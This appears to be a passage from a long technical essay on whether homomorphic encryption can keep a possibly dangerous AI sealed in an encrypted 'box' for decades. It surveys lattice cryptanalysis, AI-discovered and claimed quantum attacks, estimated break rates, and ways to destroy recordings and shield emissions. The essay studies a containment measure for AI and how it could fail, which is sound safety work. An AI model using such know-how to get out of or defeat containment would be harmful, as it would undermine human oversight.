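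There are still far too many such secrets to try them all, but an attacker can guess where some of the zeros are. Suppose the attacker picks a quarter of the 16,384 positions at random and assumes that they all contain zeros. This guess removes a quarter of the unknowns and is right with probability about 0.75^64, or one in 100 million. With a 430-bit modulus, the formulas above then give β ≈ 210 instead of 330, which reduces the work per attempt by a factor of about 2^34. The attacker needs about 2^27 attempts, so the total work falls by a factor of roughly 2^7. Against an ordinary secret with about 10,900 nonzero entries, the same guess would practically never be right.

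Better versions of the attack allow for a few nonzero entries among the guessed positions, or reuse work between guesses. Ogilvie (2026), in *On the Concrete Hardness Gap Between MLWE and LWE*, found a way to reuse work in the ring version of LWE. Multiplying a polynomial by X shifts its coefficients by one place and reverses the sign of the one that wraps around. Each shift turns the recorded equations into new ones with an equally small secret and the same public matrix, so the attacker can do the slow lattice reduction once and use it for all the shifts. For the sparse secrets common in homomorphic encryption, Ogilvie estimates that this lowers security by up to 15 bits compared with the usual estimates, which ignore the ring.

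### Machine-learning attacks

Researchers have also trained machine-learning models to find sparse secrets. The best-known attack, SALSA, turns a few thousand LWE equations into about two million by combining them and applying lattice reduction. It then trains a transformer, the type of neural network used in modern language models, to predict b from a. If the predictions are better than chance, the network must have learned something about the secret, which the attacker can extract with specially chosen inputs.

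A related attack, Cool & Cruel, exploits the fact that lattice reduction shrinks the coefficients of some of the secret's entries in the equations but leaves the others as large as before. The attacker guesses the entries with large coefficients by brute force and finds the rest by a simple statistical fit.

Wenger and colleagues tested both attacks with the dimensions and modulus of ML-KEM's smallest version, but with much sparser secrets. They recovered secrets with 9 to 11 nonzero entries in 28 to 36 hours, while the plain primal attack found none in more than 1,100 hours. A real ML-KEM secret of this size has about 350 nonzero entries out of 512, so these recoveries are weak evidence about the security of ML-KEM itself. They also recovered sparse secrets at N = 1,024 with moduli of 26 and 29 bits, sizes relevant to homomorphic encryption. They could recover secrets with many more nonzero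 entries when a poor random number generator had produced the public vectors.

*NoMod* (Bassotto, Franch and colleagues, 2025) replaced the neural network with a linear regression that treats wrap-arounds modulo q as outliers. The fitted coefficients estimate the secret's entries. The method recovered binary secrets with 350 entries, and sparse secrets in settings modelled on ML-KEM.

Meta's researchers think AI attacks can still improve. In *TAPAS*, Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2025) published datasets of 40 million to 400 million prepared equations to help others train larger models. They wrote that AI attacks match or beat classical ones in certain weakened settings. Pulles and Vié's experiments cast doubt on that advantage. They programmed the zero-guessing attack for graphics processors and ran it on Wenger and colleagues' test cases. It succeeded significantly more often than Cool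 & Cruel in almost all of them, and used less computing power on average.

The evidence so far suggests that sparse secrets are weak whichever method the attacker uses, and that machine learning adds little. Better models could change this, and someone with a recording can wait for them. Operators who need decades of secrecy can avoid most of this risk by using a secret with the usual share of nonzero entries, as the OpenFHE example with 19 levels of bootstrapping does.

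### How fast the estimates for ML-KEM have moved

ML-KEM, the standard method for agreeing on keys, attracts far more attention than any homomorphic scheme, so its recent history gives some idea of how quickly security estimates can fall.

In August 2025, cryptographers presented a new dual attack with an analysis that avoids the disputed independence assumption. By their estimate, the three versions of ML-KEM fall 3.5, 11.9 and 12.3 bits short of the 143, 207 and 272 bits that NIST requires.

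Two months later, Karenin, Kirshanova and colleagues (2025), in *Fast Slicer for Batch-CVP*, published a working version of a hybrid attack, which guesses some entries of the secret and solves a smaller lattice problem for the rest. It handles a large batch of guesses together instead of starting afresh for each one. If the primal attack takes T operations, the hybrid attack should take about T^(1−K), where

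K ≈ 1 / (1 + H/0.058)

and H is the entropy of one entry, a measure of how hard it is to guess. For the two larger versions of ML-KEM, H is about 2.03 bits and K about 0.028, so an attack of 2^200 operations would become about 2^5.6 times cheaper. For a homomorphic secret with equally likely entries −1, 0 and 1, K would be about 0.035, which means a loss of 4 to 5 bits at the 128-bit level and 9 at the 256-bit level. That is a rough guide, because the formula holds for hard instances in very large dimensions, and the large moduli of homomorphic schemes may change the result.

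Karenin and colleagues measured speed-ups of up to a factor of 5, or 2.3 bits, for secrets with 160 to 210 entries. They also showed that the attack has no advantage against the parameters Regev originally suggested for LWE. Bernstein (2025) tentatively suggested that the security loss might be about 10 bits at the sizes people use.

Ogilvie's method followed in February 2026 and takes another 2 to 3 bits off ML-KEM's security. Bernstein (2026) expected this loss to combine with the larger one from October if the idea works. The total loss would then be between 7 and 13 bits.

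Others judge ML-KEM's margins to be intact. In an evaluation for Japan's CRYPTREC, PQShield (2026) concluded that all versions meet or exceed their target levels under both the Core-SVP and the MATZOV cost models, and that attacks that exploit the algebraic structure do no better than general attacks. Ducas, Engelberts and de Perthuis (2025), in *Predicting module-lattice reduction*, found that in the rings ML-KEM uses, a form of BKZ adapted to this structure needs larger blocks than ordinary BKZ. This doesn't contradict Ogilvie, who uses the structure to share work between guesses and leaves the reduction itself unchanged.

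The two sides disagree less than they appear to. Uncertainty in these estimates can shift a security level by more than 10 bits in either direction, so the same version can exceed its target in one model and miss it in another. No one has suggested that any of these attacks is practical.

Over a longer period, the losses can be large. The cr.yp.to blog's *Understanding lattice risks* (2026) describes a 2010 proposal for LWE encryption in dimension 256, which supposedly took about 2^150 operations to break. Many papers have since removed a few bits each. The formulas above now give roughly 2^95 with overheads, a loss of 55 bits in about 15 years, or 3.7 bits a year. By contrast, the tables for homomorphic encryption moved by about two bits in the six years after 2018. Much of the earlier loss probably came from researchers learning how to attack LWE properly, but the improvements since October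 2025 show that they are still learning.

### From bits to years

These rates make it possible to convert a security level into a rough lifetime. If the cost of the attack halves r times a year and the attacker can afford 2^B operations now, a level of λ bits lasts

(λ − B)/r years.

A reasonable value for B is 90, since 2^90 is about 10^27, roughly the number of arithmetic operations in one of the largest AI training runs. A plausible middle value for r is 1.5 bits a year, with half a bit from cheaper hardware and one bit from better algorithms. At that rate, 128-bit security lasts about 25 years and 256-bit security about 110.

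| Assumption | 128 bits | 192 bits | 256 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| r = 1.5 | 25 years | 68 years | 111 years |
| r = 1.5, after a 10% cut in the level | 17 years | 55 years | 94 years |
| r = 1.5, after a halving of the level | already broken | 4 years | 25 years |
| r = 0.8, as with the homomorphic tables since 2018 | 48 years | 128 years | 208 years |
| r = 4.2, as with dimension 256 since 2010 | 9 years | 24 years | 40 years |

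The last two rows also include half a bit a year for hardware.

A 10 per cent cut is about three times the effect of Karenin and colleagues' attack on a homomorphic secret, so a few more papers of that kind could produce it. Halving the exponent would require a much better idea, but it has happened to the lattice-based signature scheme HAWK.

For a two-year run whose contents must stay secret for 50 years, r = 1.5 requires a security level of at least 90 + 1.5 × 52 = 168 bits. The usual 128 bits are not enough, even without a sudden advance in attacks. A 75-year period requires about 206 bits, or 228 to allow for a 10 per cent cut in the exponent, so a 256-bit setting covers both. If the exponent might halve, the 50-year case needs 336 bits.

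The results are much more sensitive to r than to B. An attacker with a thousand times the budget gains 10 bits, which shortens every lifetime by about seven years at r = 1.5. But if algorithms keep improving as fast as they did in the years after 2010, even 256 bits last only 40 years.

Over very long periods, the formula overestimates hardware progress. If hardware kept gaining half a bit a year, 2^145 operations would be within reach after 110 years. Erasing even one bit per operation at room temperature would then take at least 200 times the energy the world uses in a year, so hardware progress must eventually slow unless computers can avoid erasing information. There is no comparable limit on improvements in algorithms.

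### The price of a higher level

Operators can raise the security level by doubling N while keeping the modulus the same. The following table shows the effect for the OpenFHE example, with its 1,511-bit ciphertexts and 1,691-bit evaluation key. The levels are estimates from the formulas above, adjusted to fit Bossuat and colleagues' tables, and the last row is beyond the range of those tables.

| N | Security level | Size of one ciphertext | Time per operation |
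|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | about 130 bits | 25 MB | 1 |
| 131,072 | about 285 bits | 50 MB | 2.1 |
| 262,144 | about 600 bits | 99 MB | 4.5 |

The time grows in proportion to N·log N. The number-theoretic transform scales at this rate, which Bossuat and colleagues give as a lower bound for the main operations. Key size grows in proportion to N. One evaluation key in this example takes up about 83 megabytes at N = 65,536, and a program usually needs many.

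At N = 131,072, each ciphertext also has room for twice as many values, so a large encrypted program takes up no more space than before. If the box keeps all that room filled with useful work, the time per value rises by only about 6 per cent. A neural network with billions of weights has plenty of values to process at once. A program that performs one small step after another cannot use the extra room and takes slightly more than twice as long.

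The overhead is higher for TFHE, which handles small values one at a time. Doubling the number of secret entries raises its security from 128 to 256 bits at about the same level of error. A refresh performs one round of polynomial multiplications for each entry of one secret, and the length of the polynomials depends on the other secret. Both secrets need twice as many entries, so a refresh takes about 4.4 times as long and its key becomes four times as large.

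These factors multiply the existing overhead. At a slowdown of 1,000 to 1,000,000 times, an hour of ordinary computing takes between 42 days and 114 years at N = 65,536. At N = 131,072, it takes between 89 days and about 240 years if the extra room brings no benefit. Operators who can accept the first figure can probably accept the second, since doubling N roughly doubles a running time that encryption has already multiplied by at least 1,000. A slower run also slightly increases the security required, because the encryption must hold for longer. A run that takes two years instead of one needs 1.5 more bits of security at r = 1.5, and doubling N provides about 155.

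## Breaks that larger parameters may not cover

Doubling N adds about 155 bits of security in the OpenFHE example because the work of lattice reduction grows exponentially with N. With a new attack, the work can grow more slowly. If an attack takes about 2^√N operations, doubling N multiplies the exponent by only 1.4. If it takes N^10 operations, doubling N adds ten bits, however large N is. Cryptographers have found attacks of both kinds on early homomorphic schemes.

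### Short generators and the first homomorphic schemes

Gentry's 2009 scheme does not use LWE. Its standard version and a simpler variant that Nigel Smart and Frederik Vercauteren published in 2010 both work with polynomials modulo X^N + 1, where N is a power of two. In the simpler variant, the secret key is a polynomial g with small coefficients. The public key describes the ideal of g, which is the set of all its multiples. Many other polynomials generate the same ideal, and nearly all of them have huge coefficients, so the description does not reveal g.

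An attacker first finds any generator of the ideal, then shortens it. Numbers of the form a + b√2, where a and b are integers, illustrate the shortening. The number u = 1 + √2 is a unit because its inverse, √2 − 1, has the same form. Multiplying a generator by a unit gives another generator.

Suppose the secret is 5 + √2 and the attacker has found 45 + 32√2, which is (5 + √2)·u³, where u = 1 + √2. Each number has two sizes, one computed with +√2 and one with −√2. For 45 + 32√2 they are 90.25 and 0.25, with natural logarithms 4.50 and −1.37. Every factor of u adds 0.88 to the first logarithm and subtracts 0.88 from the second. Half the difference between the two logarithms is 2.93, or 3.33 times 0.88. The attacker rounds 3.33 to 3, divides 45 + 32√2 by u³, and gets the secret, 5 + √2.

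The real ring has many independent units, so the attacker must round in many dimensions at once. Cramer, Ducas, Peikert and Regev showed in 2016 that this rounding is easy in the rings cryptographers use. Finding the first generator is the hard step, and Biasse and Song gave a quantum algorithm that does it in polynomial time. The cr.yp.to blog notes that the same attack applies to Gentry's scheme in its standard ring, and that the analysis of the attack's speed relies on a well-supported conjecture in number theory. No practical N would protect a recording of either scheme from a large quantum computer.

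Larger parameters still help against an attacker with an ordinary computer, but less than they used to. In 2017, Biasse, Espitau and colleagues found a method that takes roughly 2^√N operations, ignoring smaller factors. They used it to recover a Smart-Vercauteren key at the smallest size its designers had proposed, N = 256. Against this attack, doubling the security level requires quadrupling N.

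These attacks weakened an argument for the security of ring-LWE, the version of LWE that most homomorphic schemes use, although they do not extend to ring-LWE itself. A 2012 proof showed that ring-LWE is hard if certain problems about ideals are hard in the worst case. According to the cr.yp.to blog, no expert today would rely on those problems.

### NTRU keys with a large modulus

Another group of homomorphic schemes is based on NTRU, an encryption scheme from the 1990s. The key holder picks two polynomials f and g with small coefficients and publishes h = g/f mod q. With whole numbers in place of polynomials, f = 3, g = 5 and q = 101 give h = 69, because 3·69 = 207, which is 5 modulo 101. The pairs (x, y) with y = 69x mod 101 form a lattice, and (3, 5) is its shortest vector.

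When f and g are polynomials with N coefficients, the lattice has 2N dimensions and contains N shifted copies of the secret, all equally short. The copies hardly matter when q is small, but homomorphic schemes need a large q, which stretches the rest of the lattice and leaves the copies generating a sublattice of unusually small volume.

In 2016, Albrecht, Bai and Ducas, and independently Cheon, Jeong and Lee, exploited this by moving the problem into a smaller ring, which reduces the dimension. A year later, Kirchner and Fouque showed that ordinary lattice reduction on the full lattice works as well or better. They broke several concrete instances of YASHE, a homomorphic scheme from 2013.

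Their argument gives a rough formula. Take the part of each basis vector that is perpendicular to all the earlier ones. In a reduced basis, the lengths of these parts fall from q to 1, by a factor of about δ² at each step, so the logarithm of the product of the last N lengths is about (ln q)²/(16 ln δ). That product can never exceed the volume of an N-dimensional lattice contained in the larger one. The copies of the secret span a volume of about v^N, where v is the length of (f, g). If reduction would push the product above v^N, it must already have found the secret's part of the lattice. The attack therefore succeeds at about

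ln δ ≈ (ln q)² / (16·N·ln v).

For LWE, the corresponding value was ln q/(4N). Doubling the number of bits in q requires N to be about twice as large for LWE and about four times as large for an NTRU key.

A high nominal security level does not protect against this attack. Bossuat and colleagues' tables list N = 131,072 with a 1,866-bit modulus as having 256-bit security. With a YASHE key and one-bit messages, the formula gives ln δ ≈ 0.125. LLL, the fastest form of lattice reduction, reaches about 0.022, and lower values mean stronger reduction, so a polynomial-time attack would recover the key. Restoring 128-bit security would require an N of nearly three million.

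### Reading a recording of CryptoNets

Microsoft's CryptoNets (2016), the best-known program to run under YASHE, was a neural network that recognised handwritten digits in encrypted images with 99 per cent accuracy. One published setting used N = 8,192 and q = 2^383 − 2^33 + 1, with messages taken modulo numbers t slightly above 2^40.

That setting is too weak even without the NTRU attack. YASHE builds its key from f = t·f′ + 1 and h = t·g/f, where f′ and g are small. Rearranging gives g = f′·h + h/t, which is a ring-LWE equation with secret f′ and error g. For 128-bit security at N = 8,192, Bossuat and colleagues allow a modulus of at most 214 bits, and CryptoNets used 383 bits. By the formulas for the primal attack, blocks of about 130 vectors are enough, and the attack takes about 2^71 operations, well below the 2^90 that a rich attacker can perform.

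The NTRU attack reduces the work much further. If f′ has entries −1, 0 and 1, the length v is about 74·2^40, because f is t times larger than f′. The formula then gives ln δ ≈ 0.017. LLL falls slightly short of this, but reduction with blocks of 20 vectors reaches about 0.013. The lattice has 16,384 dimensions, so the calculation would be large, but no step would take exponential time.

A well-equipped group today could therefore very probably read a recording of CryptoNets made with this setting, although nobody appears to have published an attempt. The group would learn which digits people had drawn, but not the network's weights, which the server held unencrypted. If the same recording had contained a dangerous AI, the AI would have stayed secret for about ten years at most. Microsoft has since moved its SEAL library from YASHE to BFV, which uses ring-LWE.

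### Chen's quantum algorithm

On 10 April 2024, Yilei Chen of Tsinghua University posted a quantum algorithm that he said solved LWE in polynomial time if the modulus q was large enough compared with the errors. For errors of fixed size, q had to exceed roughly n², where n is the number of entries in the secret.

ML-KEM was outside that range because its smallest version has 512 entries, and 512² is 262,144, while its modulus q is only 3,329. Homomorphic schemes were far inside it. At N = 65,536, N² is 2^32, and q can have more than 1,700 bits. If q is larger than the algorithm can use, the attacker can scale all the numbers down to a smaller modulus and accept a little rounding error. If Chen had been right, anyone with a recorded box and a large quantum computer could have read it, whatever security level the operators had chosen.

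The paper was 63 pages long, and Bruce Schneier guessed in Communications of the ACM that few cryptographers could understand all of it. Even so, within days reviewers found a fatal flaw in the ninth step, where the algorithm extends a quantum state in only one coordinate and loses the regular pattern that the next step needs. Zhang (2025) proposed a replacement for that step in *Exact Coset Sampling for Quantum Lattice Algorithms*. Apon (2025) replied in *So about that Quantum Lattice Thing* that the replacement rests on a misunderstanding of basic quantum mechanics.

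Schneier (2024) concluded in *Lattice-Based Cryptosystems and Quantum Cryptanalysis* that systems should be able to change algorithms easily. However, changing algorithms cannot protect existing recordings.

### Luo's claim

In April and May 2026, Ming-Xing Luo of Southwest Jiaotong University posted four papers that extended the attack on principal ideals. He claimed that a quantum computer with about 1,400 error-corrected qubits could break ML-KEM and several other lattice schemes at every standard size.

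*A New Paper Claims to Break ML-KEM, Falcon, Hawk, and NTRU* (Ivezic, 2026) reports the objection that ended the claim against ML-KEM. Luo's method looks for a short generator of an ideal computed from the determinant of the public key's lattice, but that determinant does not depend on the secret. For example, the toy lattice built earlier from two LWE equations has a triangular basis, so its determinant is the product of the diagonal entries, 64·64·1·1·1 = 4,096. The secret affects only the off-diagonal entries 34 and 60. Two keys with the same public matrix and different secrets therefore have the same determinant, and no analysis of the determinant can tell them apart.

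Daniel Apon, formerly a cryptographer at NIST, confirmed this. Thomas Espitau, whose earlier work Luo had cited, added that the method outputs a single ring element, but an attack on ML-KEM needs a vector of several. Ivezic and his colleague Jasmine Sandler also found that the algorithm treats √2 as a unit, although the inverse of √2 is not in the ring. They also found that the algorithm would need nearly three million qubits according to its own precision formula. Luo had not tested it even on small examples, which an ordinary computer could have handled.

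### Simon and the dihedral coset problem

Daniel Simon, whose work in the early 1990s led to Shor's algorithm, made a more serious claim. He finished a draft of *A Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for the Dihedral Coset Problem* on 31 July 2026, and it became public in early August.

The problem is to find a hidden number d modulo M. Each sample is a quantum state that combines (0, x) with (1, x + d) for a random x. Measuring it directly gives only one of these two pairs, from which the solver learns nothing about d. The solver can instead transform the sample into a known random label k and a single qubit whose two parts differ in phase by k·d/M of a full turn.

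Suppose M is 16 and two samples have labels 3 and 5. Taken together, their qubits have two parts that differ by (3 + 5)·d/16, or d/2 turns. That amounts to no turn if d is even and half a turn if d is odd, which a measurement can distinguish. For a large M, the solver has to find labels that add up to exactly M/2, which is itself a hard problem. Regev showed in 2004 that a fast method for finding such sums would solve the dihedral coset problem, which would in turn solve important lattice problems. Later work extended the connection to LWE, and Wen and Zheng (2026) linked a structured form of the coset problem to the module version of LWE that ML-KEM uses.

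Simon claimed to have found a way around the sums. If he was right, quantum computers could solve LWE in polynomial time, including the plain version without a ring. Cautious designers choose plain LWE to avoid attacks on algebraic structure, but his method would have applied to it most directly.

Specialists soon found gaps in the proof. Gupte, Ragavan and Zhandry (2026), in *The ePrint:2026/1591 Quantum Algorithm Does Not Solve DCP*, showed that the algorithm was also flawed. It can run almost unchanged on the leading third of each label's bits, and they proved that those bits are not enough to find the lowest bit of d. In the small example, an algorithm that used only the first three of the four bits could not distinguish the labels 3 and 5 from 2 and 4, which add up to 6 instead of 8. They published a computer-checkable proof, which Bernstein (2026) reads as showing that Simon's method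 needs at least 2^(n/9) operations for each success, where n is the number of bits in M.

Ivezic (2026), in *Daniel Simon Claims a Polynomial-Time Quantum Algorithm for Lattice Problems*, follows the dispute to 11 October. Simon had added a note about the refutation on 7 October and posted a revised version the next day. Gupte and colleagues had not withdrawn their refutation by then. Their refutation covers a broad class of algorithms, so a successful revision would probably have to use the labels quite differently. Until someone shows such a revision, Simon's claim gives no reason to think that LWE is easy.

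Even a correct version would have been slow at first, because Simon's construction used about n^13 samples. Someone with a recording could have waited for improvements. Bernstein pointed out that the exponent in the running time of one primality test fell from 12 to 6 as mathematicians improved it.

### What an AI found in HAWK

HAWK is a digital signature scheme that had reached the third round of a NIST competition. Its security rests on the lattice isomorphism problem, in which an attacker must recognise a known lattice in disguise. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's AI model Claude Mythos Preview found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that two years of expert review had missed. Earlier work had shown that such a symmetry would permit a faster attack, but nobody knew one was accessible.

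The model needed about 60 hours and $100,000 of computing. Several copies worked in parallel, and one rejected the key idea as infeasible before another made it work. The person in charge was not an expert on lattices and mostly helped with project management.

Anthropic estimates that breaking HAWK-256, a small test version, takes 2^38 operations instead of 2^64. It gives no figures for the two full-size versions and says only that attacks on them remain impractical. The attack roughly halves the exponent, so if the full-size versions had just met NIST's requirements of 143 and 272 bits, they would now have about 72 and 136 bits of security.

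Doubling HAWK's key size would restore its original security level. But HAWK's main advantage was its small size, and its designers withdrew it in July 2026, according to *From HAWK Withdrawal to 7-Round AES* (2026). The attack does not affect LWE.

Matthew Green considers the result a warning about public-key cryptography in general. He points out on his blog, Cryptography Engineering, that the attack needed no new mathematics, only a more thorough use of known tools. Ciphers such as AES are deliberately messy, which leaves attackers little structure to exploit. Public-key encryption needs a problem with a neat hidden shortcut, and people have found only a handful of such problems. Too few people have studied them to rule out undiscovered good attacks, so Green sees "a lot of fertile ground for AIs".

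He also mentions that AI might break all these problems. Homomorphic encryption would then be broken too, because anyone can turn a homomorphic scheme into a public-key one.

### A quantum attack on the ring structure

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic published another result by its models, a quantum algorithm for some versions of ring-LWE and module-LWE. This result does concern the mathematics behind homomorphic encryption. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by cryptographers who had seen the work in advance, gives the algorithm's running time as n^(poly(k)·log n), where n is the degree of the polynomials and the rank k is the number of polynomials in one lattice vector. For a fixed rank, this is quasi-polynomial, slower than any polynomial but much faster than exponential.

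The attack is useless at today's parameter sizes. CIRG estimates that breaking the smallest version of ML-KEM would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. In NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026), Vinod Vaikuntanathan of MIT, a pioneer of LWE-based homomorphic encryption, says the attack would matter only with quantum computers larger than the Earth.

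The attack's scaling is less reassuring for a box. ML-KEM keeps the degree n at 256 and reaches higher security by raising the rank k, which makes the attack much slower. Homomorphic schemes usually keep the rank as low as possible and raise n. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, explains that the attack needs extremely large degrees, far above the standards' maximum of 1,024, but homomorphic schemes already use degrees of 65,536 and more.

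For a fixed rank, the running time has the form 2^(c·(log₂ n)²) for some constant c. The table compares this with the running time of ordinary lattice reduction for the OpenFHE example, using two invented values of c that are much lower than the current value.

| N | Lattice reduction | Quasi-polynomial attack, c = 1 | Quasi-polynomial attack, c = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,536 | 130 bits | 256 bits | 128 bits |
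| 131,072 | 285 bits | 289 bits | 145 bits |
| 262,144 | 600 bits | 324 bits | 162 bits |

With c = 0.5, doubling N would add 17 bits instead of 155. Judging by CIRG's figure for ML-KEM, c is currently at least 16, and the attack does not threaten any setting in the table. The constant may already be lower for the small ranks in homomorphic encryption, because the cost is exponential in a polynomial of the rank, as the computer scientist Scott Aaronson notes in a quotation in *Quasi-Polynomial Quantum Algorithms* (Tsai, 2026). CIRG expects improvements soon. Researchers would have to reduce c to about 0.3 to bring a 256-bit setting at N = 131,072 within reach of 2^90 operations.

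Anthropic found no better attack on unstructured lattices, such as those of plain LWE, and no better attack on any mainstream scheme using ordinary computers. In statements made on the day, quoted in The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026), it said the work lowered its long-term confidence in structured lattices and raised its confidence in unstructured ones. In CryptoPotato's *Vitalik Buterin Wants New Cryptography After Anthropic's Lattice Papers*, Ethereum co-founder Buterin applies this to homomorphic encryption, saying that the efficient schemes BFV and CKKS are affected, while GSW, a very slow scheme based on plain LWE, is not.

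Operators could therefore avoid this line of attack by using a scheme without the ring, but the ciphertexts would be far larger. In a simple plain-LWE scheme with the same N and a 1,500-bit modulus, every message bit needs its own vector of 65,536 numbers, or about 12 megabytes. An encrypted one-gigabyte program would take up nearly 100 petabytes, compared with three terabytes in the ring version.

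AI has also produced a theoretical attack for ordinary computers. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) gives a derivation that ChatGPT wrote at Smart's prompting. It applies to ring-LWE with secrets of zeros and ones, and it assumes a theorem from other preprints. Smart presents it as a derivation for mathematicians to review, not as a practical attack. The exponent of the running time is proportional to s/√(log s), where s is 8N if each error can take 39 possible values. With N = 65,536 and a constant of 1, the attack would take about 2^120,000 operations, more than trying all 2^65,536 secrets. It would become useful only at sizes that no box will ever use.

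### How often schemes break

*Quantifying risks in cryptographic selection processes*, a 2023 study by Bernstein, follows the 69 submissions to NIST's 2017 competition for quantum-resistant cryptography. Researchers had by then broken 33 of them, or 48 per cent, meaning that the smallest proposed version was easier to break than AES-128. Of the 48 still unbroken at the end of the first round, 12 were broken later. Of the 28 that NIST selected for the second round, 10 were broken. A loss of 12 out of 48 in about four and a half years is roughly 6 per cent a year.

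That figure is too high for LWE. Many of the submissions were new, and few people had examined them before the competition. Bernstein's definition also counts a scheme as broken if only its smallest version falls slightly short of the required security level, a problem that larger parameters can often fix.

Age and expert approval are still poor guarantees of security. SIKE, a scheme based on elliptic curves, dated back to a 2011 proposal, and NIST was still considering it in July 2022. Quanta Magazine's *‘Post-Quantum’ Cryptography Scheme Is Cracked on a Laptop* (2022) reports that two researchers then broke it in an hour on a laptop. Others soon reduced this to minutes. The same attack broke the largest version, which was meant to match AES-256, in less than a day. An eavesdropper who had recorded SIKE-encrypted messages in 2021 could therefore read them in 2022.

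Since 2009, designers of homomorphic encryption have relied on five main problems: ideal lattices, NTRU with a large modulus, LWE, ring-LWE, and a problem about approximate common divisors. The first lasted about seven years before the quantum attack, and the second about four. The other three have lasted 15 or 16 years each. That makes two breaks in about 57 years of combined use, or 3.5 per cent a year per problem. The sample is tiny, one of the breaks needs a quantum computer, and the problems are related, so the true rate could easily be several times higher or lower.

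Ring-LWE has gone unbroken for longer than the two schemes that were broken, and far more people have studied it, so its yearly chance of a break is probably lower. AI raises that chance, since a company can now buy 60 hours of expert-level searching for $100,000 and repeat it as often as it likes. But unsuccessful searches are also evidence, and Anthropic's models have so far failed to improve the non-quantum attacks on mainstream lattice schemes. A yearly chance of 0.5 to 3 per cent seems defensible for ring-LWE, though this range is a matter of judgement. It implies a 22 to 78 per cent chance of a break over 50 years.

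### Which breaks a 256-bit setting survives

The table assumes a setting that was rated at 256 bits before the attack, and an attacker who can afford 2^90 operations.

| Type of break | Does a 256-bit setting survive? | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Each new paper removes a few bits | Yes, for decades at recent rates | ML-KEM since 2025 |
| The exponent halves | Yes, with about 128 bits left | HAWK |
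| Quasi-polynomial quantum attack on the ring | Yes at its present cost, but a much cheaper version would leave little to gain from a larger N | Anthropic's attack on ring-LWE |
| The exponent grows only with √N | Only if N is very large, since each doubling of the level takes four times the N | Smart-Vercauteren on an ordinary computer |
| A large modulus exposes the key | No, if the modulus is large enough for bootstrapping | YASHE |
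| Polynomial-time quantum attack | No, once a large quantum computer exists | Gentry's 2009 scheme, and LWE if Chen or Simon had been right |
| Polynomial-time attack on an ordinary computer | No | SIKE |

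## Preventing and destroying recordings

A break of LWE exposes only runs whose recordings still exist. Operators who doubt that their encryption will last the whole secrecy period can try to ensure that no recordings remain when it fails.

### What has to be gone

| Item | What a reader gets from it after a break | Dangerous by itself? |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted program | The AI's code, and a replay of the run up to the first later input | Yes |
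| Snapshot of the encrypted memory | The AI's code and everything it had worked out by then | Yes |
| Encrypted inputs | The data that the operators supplied | Only as far as that data is sensitive |
| Encrypted output and verdict | The output, even if it failed the check | Only as far as the output is sensitive |
| Trace of the evaluation | Possibly the ciphertexts | Yes, if the trace is good enough and the reader has the public key |
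| Public key and evaluation key | A secret key with nothing to decrypt | No, unless the same keys protected another run |
| Trace of key generation | The secret key, even without a break | No, but it opens every ciphertext under that key |
| Trace of encryption or decryption | The plaintext, even without a break | Yes |

A backup or network copy of a recording is as dangerous as the original. Servers also make copies automatically. Backup software saves changed files every night, the operating system moves data to disk when memory runs short, and a crash can write the whole memory to a file. Before starting the run, the operators should therefore list every device that will handle it and switch off automatic copying.

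Destroying only the public keys would help little, because the ciphertexts contain similar equations. Destroying the encrypted program but keeping its snapshots would not help either, since a snapshot includes the code.

### Keeping emissions inside the building

Every 20 decibels of shielding reduces a signal's strength to a tenth. An eavesdropper can compensate by averaging more readings, but a signal ten times weaker takes 100 times as many. The earlier example of power analysis, which took 10,000 readings, would take 1 million with 20 decibels of shielding and 100 million with 40.

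| Attenuation | Signal strength left | Readings needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10,000 |
| 20 decibels | 1/10 | 1 million |
| 50 decibels | about 1/300 | 1 billion |
| 100 decibels | 1/100,000 | 100 trillion |

A long run may repeat an operation a billion times, so in this example averaging begins to fail at about 50 decibels of shielding. The operators need a good deal more, because an eavesdropper can use several antennas and several operations on the same number. The example also assumes that the noise arises outside the shield or in the eavesdropper's receiver. A shield weakens noise from the machine itself as much as the signal, so the first few tens of decibels may not help.

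The NSA's specification for shielded rooms, NSA 94-106, requires 100 decibels of attenuation for radio waves up to 10 gigahertz, but only about 20 for magnetic fields at 1 kilohertz, because slow fields pass through metal more easily. One millimetre of copper absorbs about 130 decibels at 1 megahertz but only about 4 at 1 kilohertz. However, slow signals carry little detail. An eavesdropper who receives only frequencies below 1 kilohertz gets at most 2,000 independent readings a second, each covering 1.5 million cycles of a 3-gigahertz processor.

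In practice, a shielded room leaks emissions at its doors, vents and cables. A power cable can carry a signal out of the room, much as the signal line did for the 131-B2 cipher machine. Operators can filter the cable or run the computer on batteries inside the room.

Distance also helps, because radio waves in open space lose 20 decibels for every tenfold increase in distance. If a fence keeps outsiders 100 metres from the machine instead of 1 metre, the signal they receive is 40 decibels weaker and they need 10,000 times as many readings. Adding artificial noise is less effective, since doubling the noise only quadruples the number of readings needed.

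Operators can also make averaging harder by having the machine add a fresh encryption of zero to each stored ciphertext after using it. This changes all the numbers but not the message, so an eavesdropper rarely sees the same number twice. With that change, however, a second machine can reproduce the run only if it gets the same random choices, and the operators then have to destroy the list of those choices as well.

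Operators should also check what their own instruments record. A fast sensor on the power supply may produce a usable trace. A slow meter that stores a 16-bit reading every second produces only about 63 megabytes a year, so even a perfect analysis of a year's log would reveal at most about 6 per cent of an incompressible one-gigabyte program. But 63 megabytes could in principle hold a short dangerous output, so operators should keep only the readings they need to run the machine safely.

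The machine does not need a network connection. Operators can carry the encrypted program in on one disk and the encrypted verdict and output away on another, but they then have two more disks to destroy.

### Copies that belong to other people

The operators can destroy only recordings they know about and can reach. If an eavesdropper recorded the run from across the street, or the owner of a rented machine copied its disk, the operators may never find out. They could ask the owner to delete the copy, but they could not verify that no others remained. The operators therefore have to protect against these recordings before and during the run.

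Destroying the operators' own recordings still removes much of the risk, because an archive is a good target for thieves. It contains exact, complete and labelled copies, whereas an outsider with an antenna gets a noisy trace at best.

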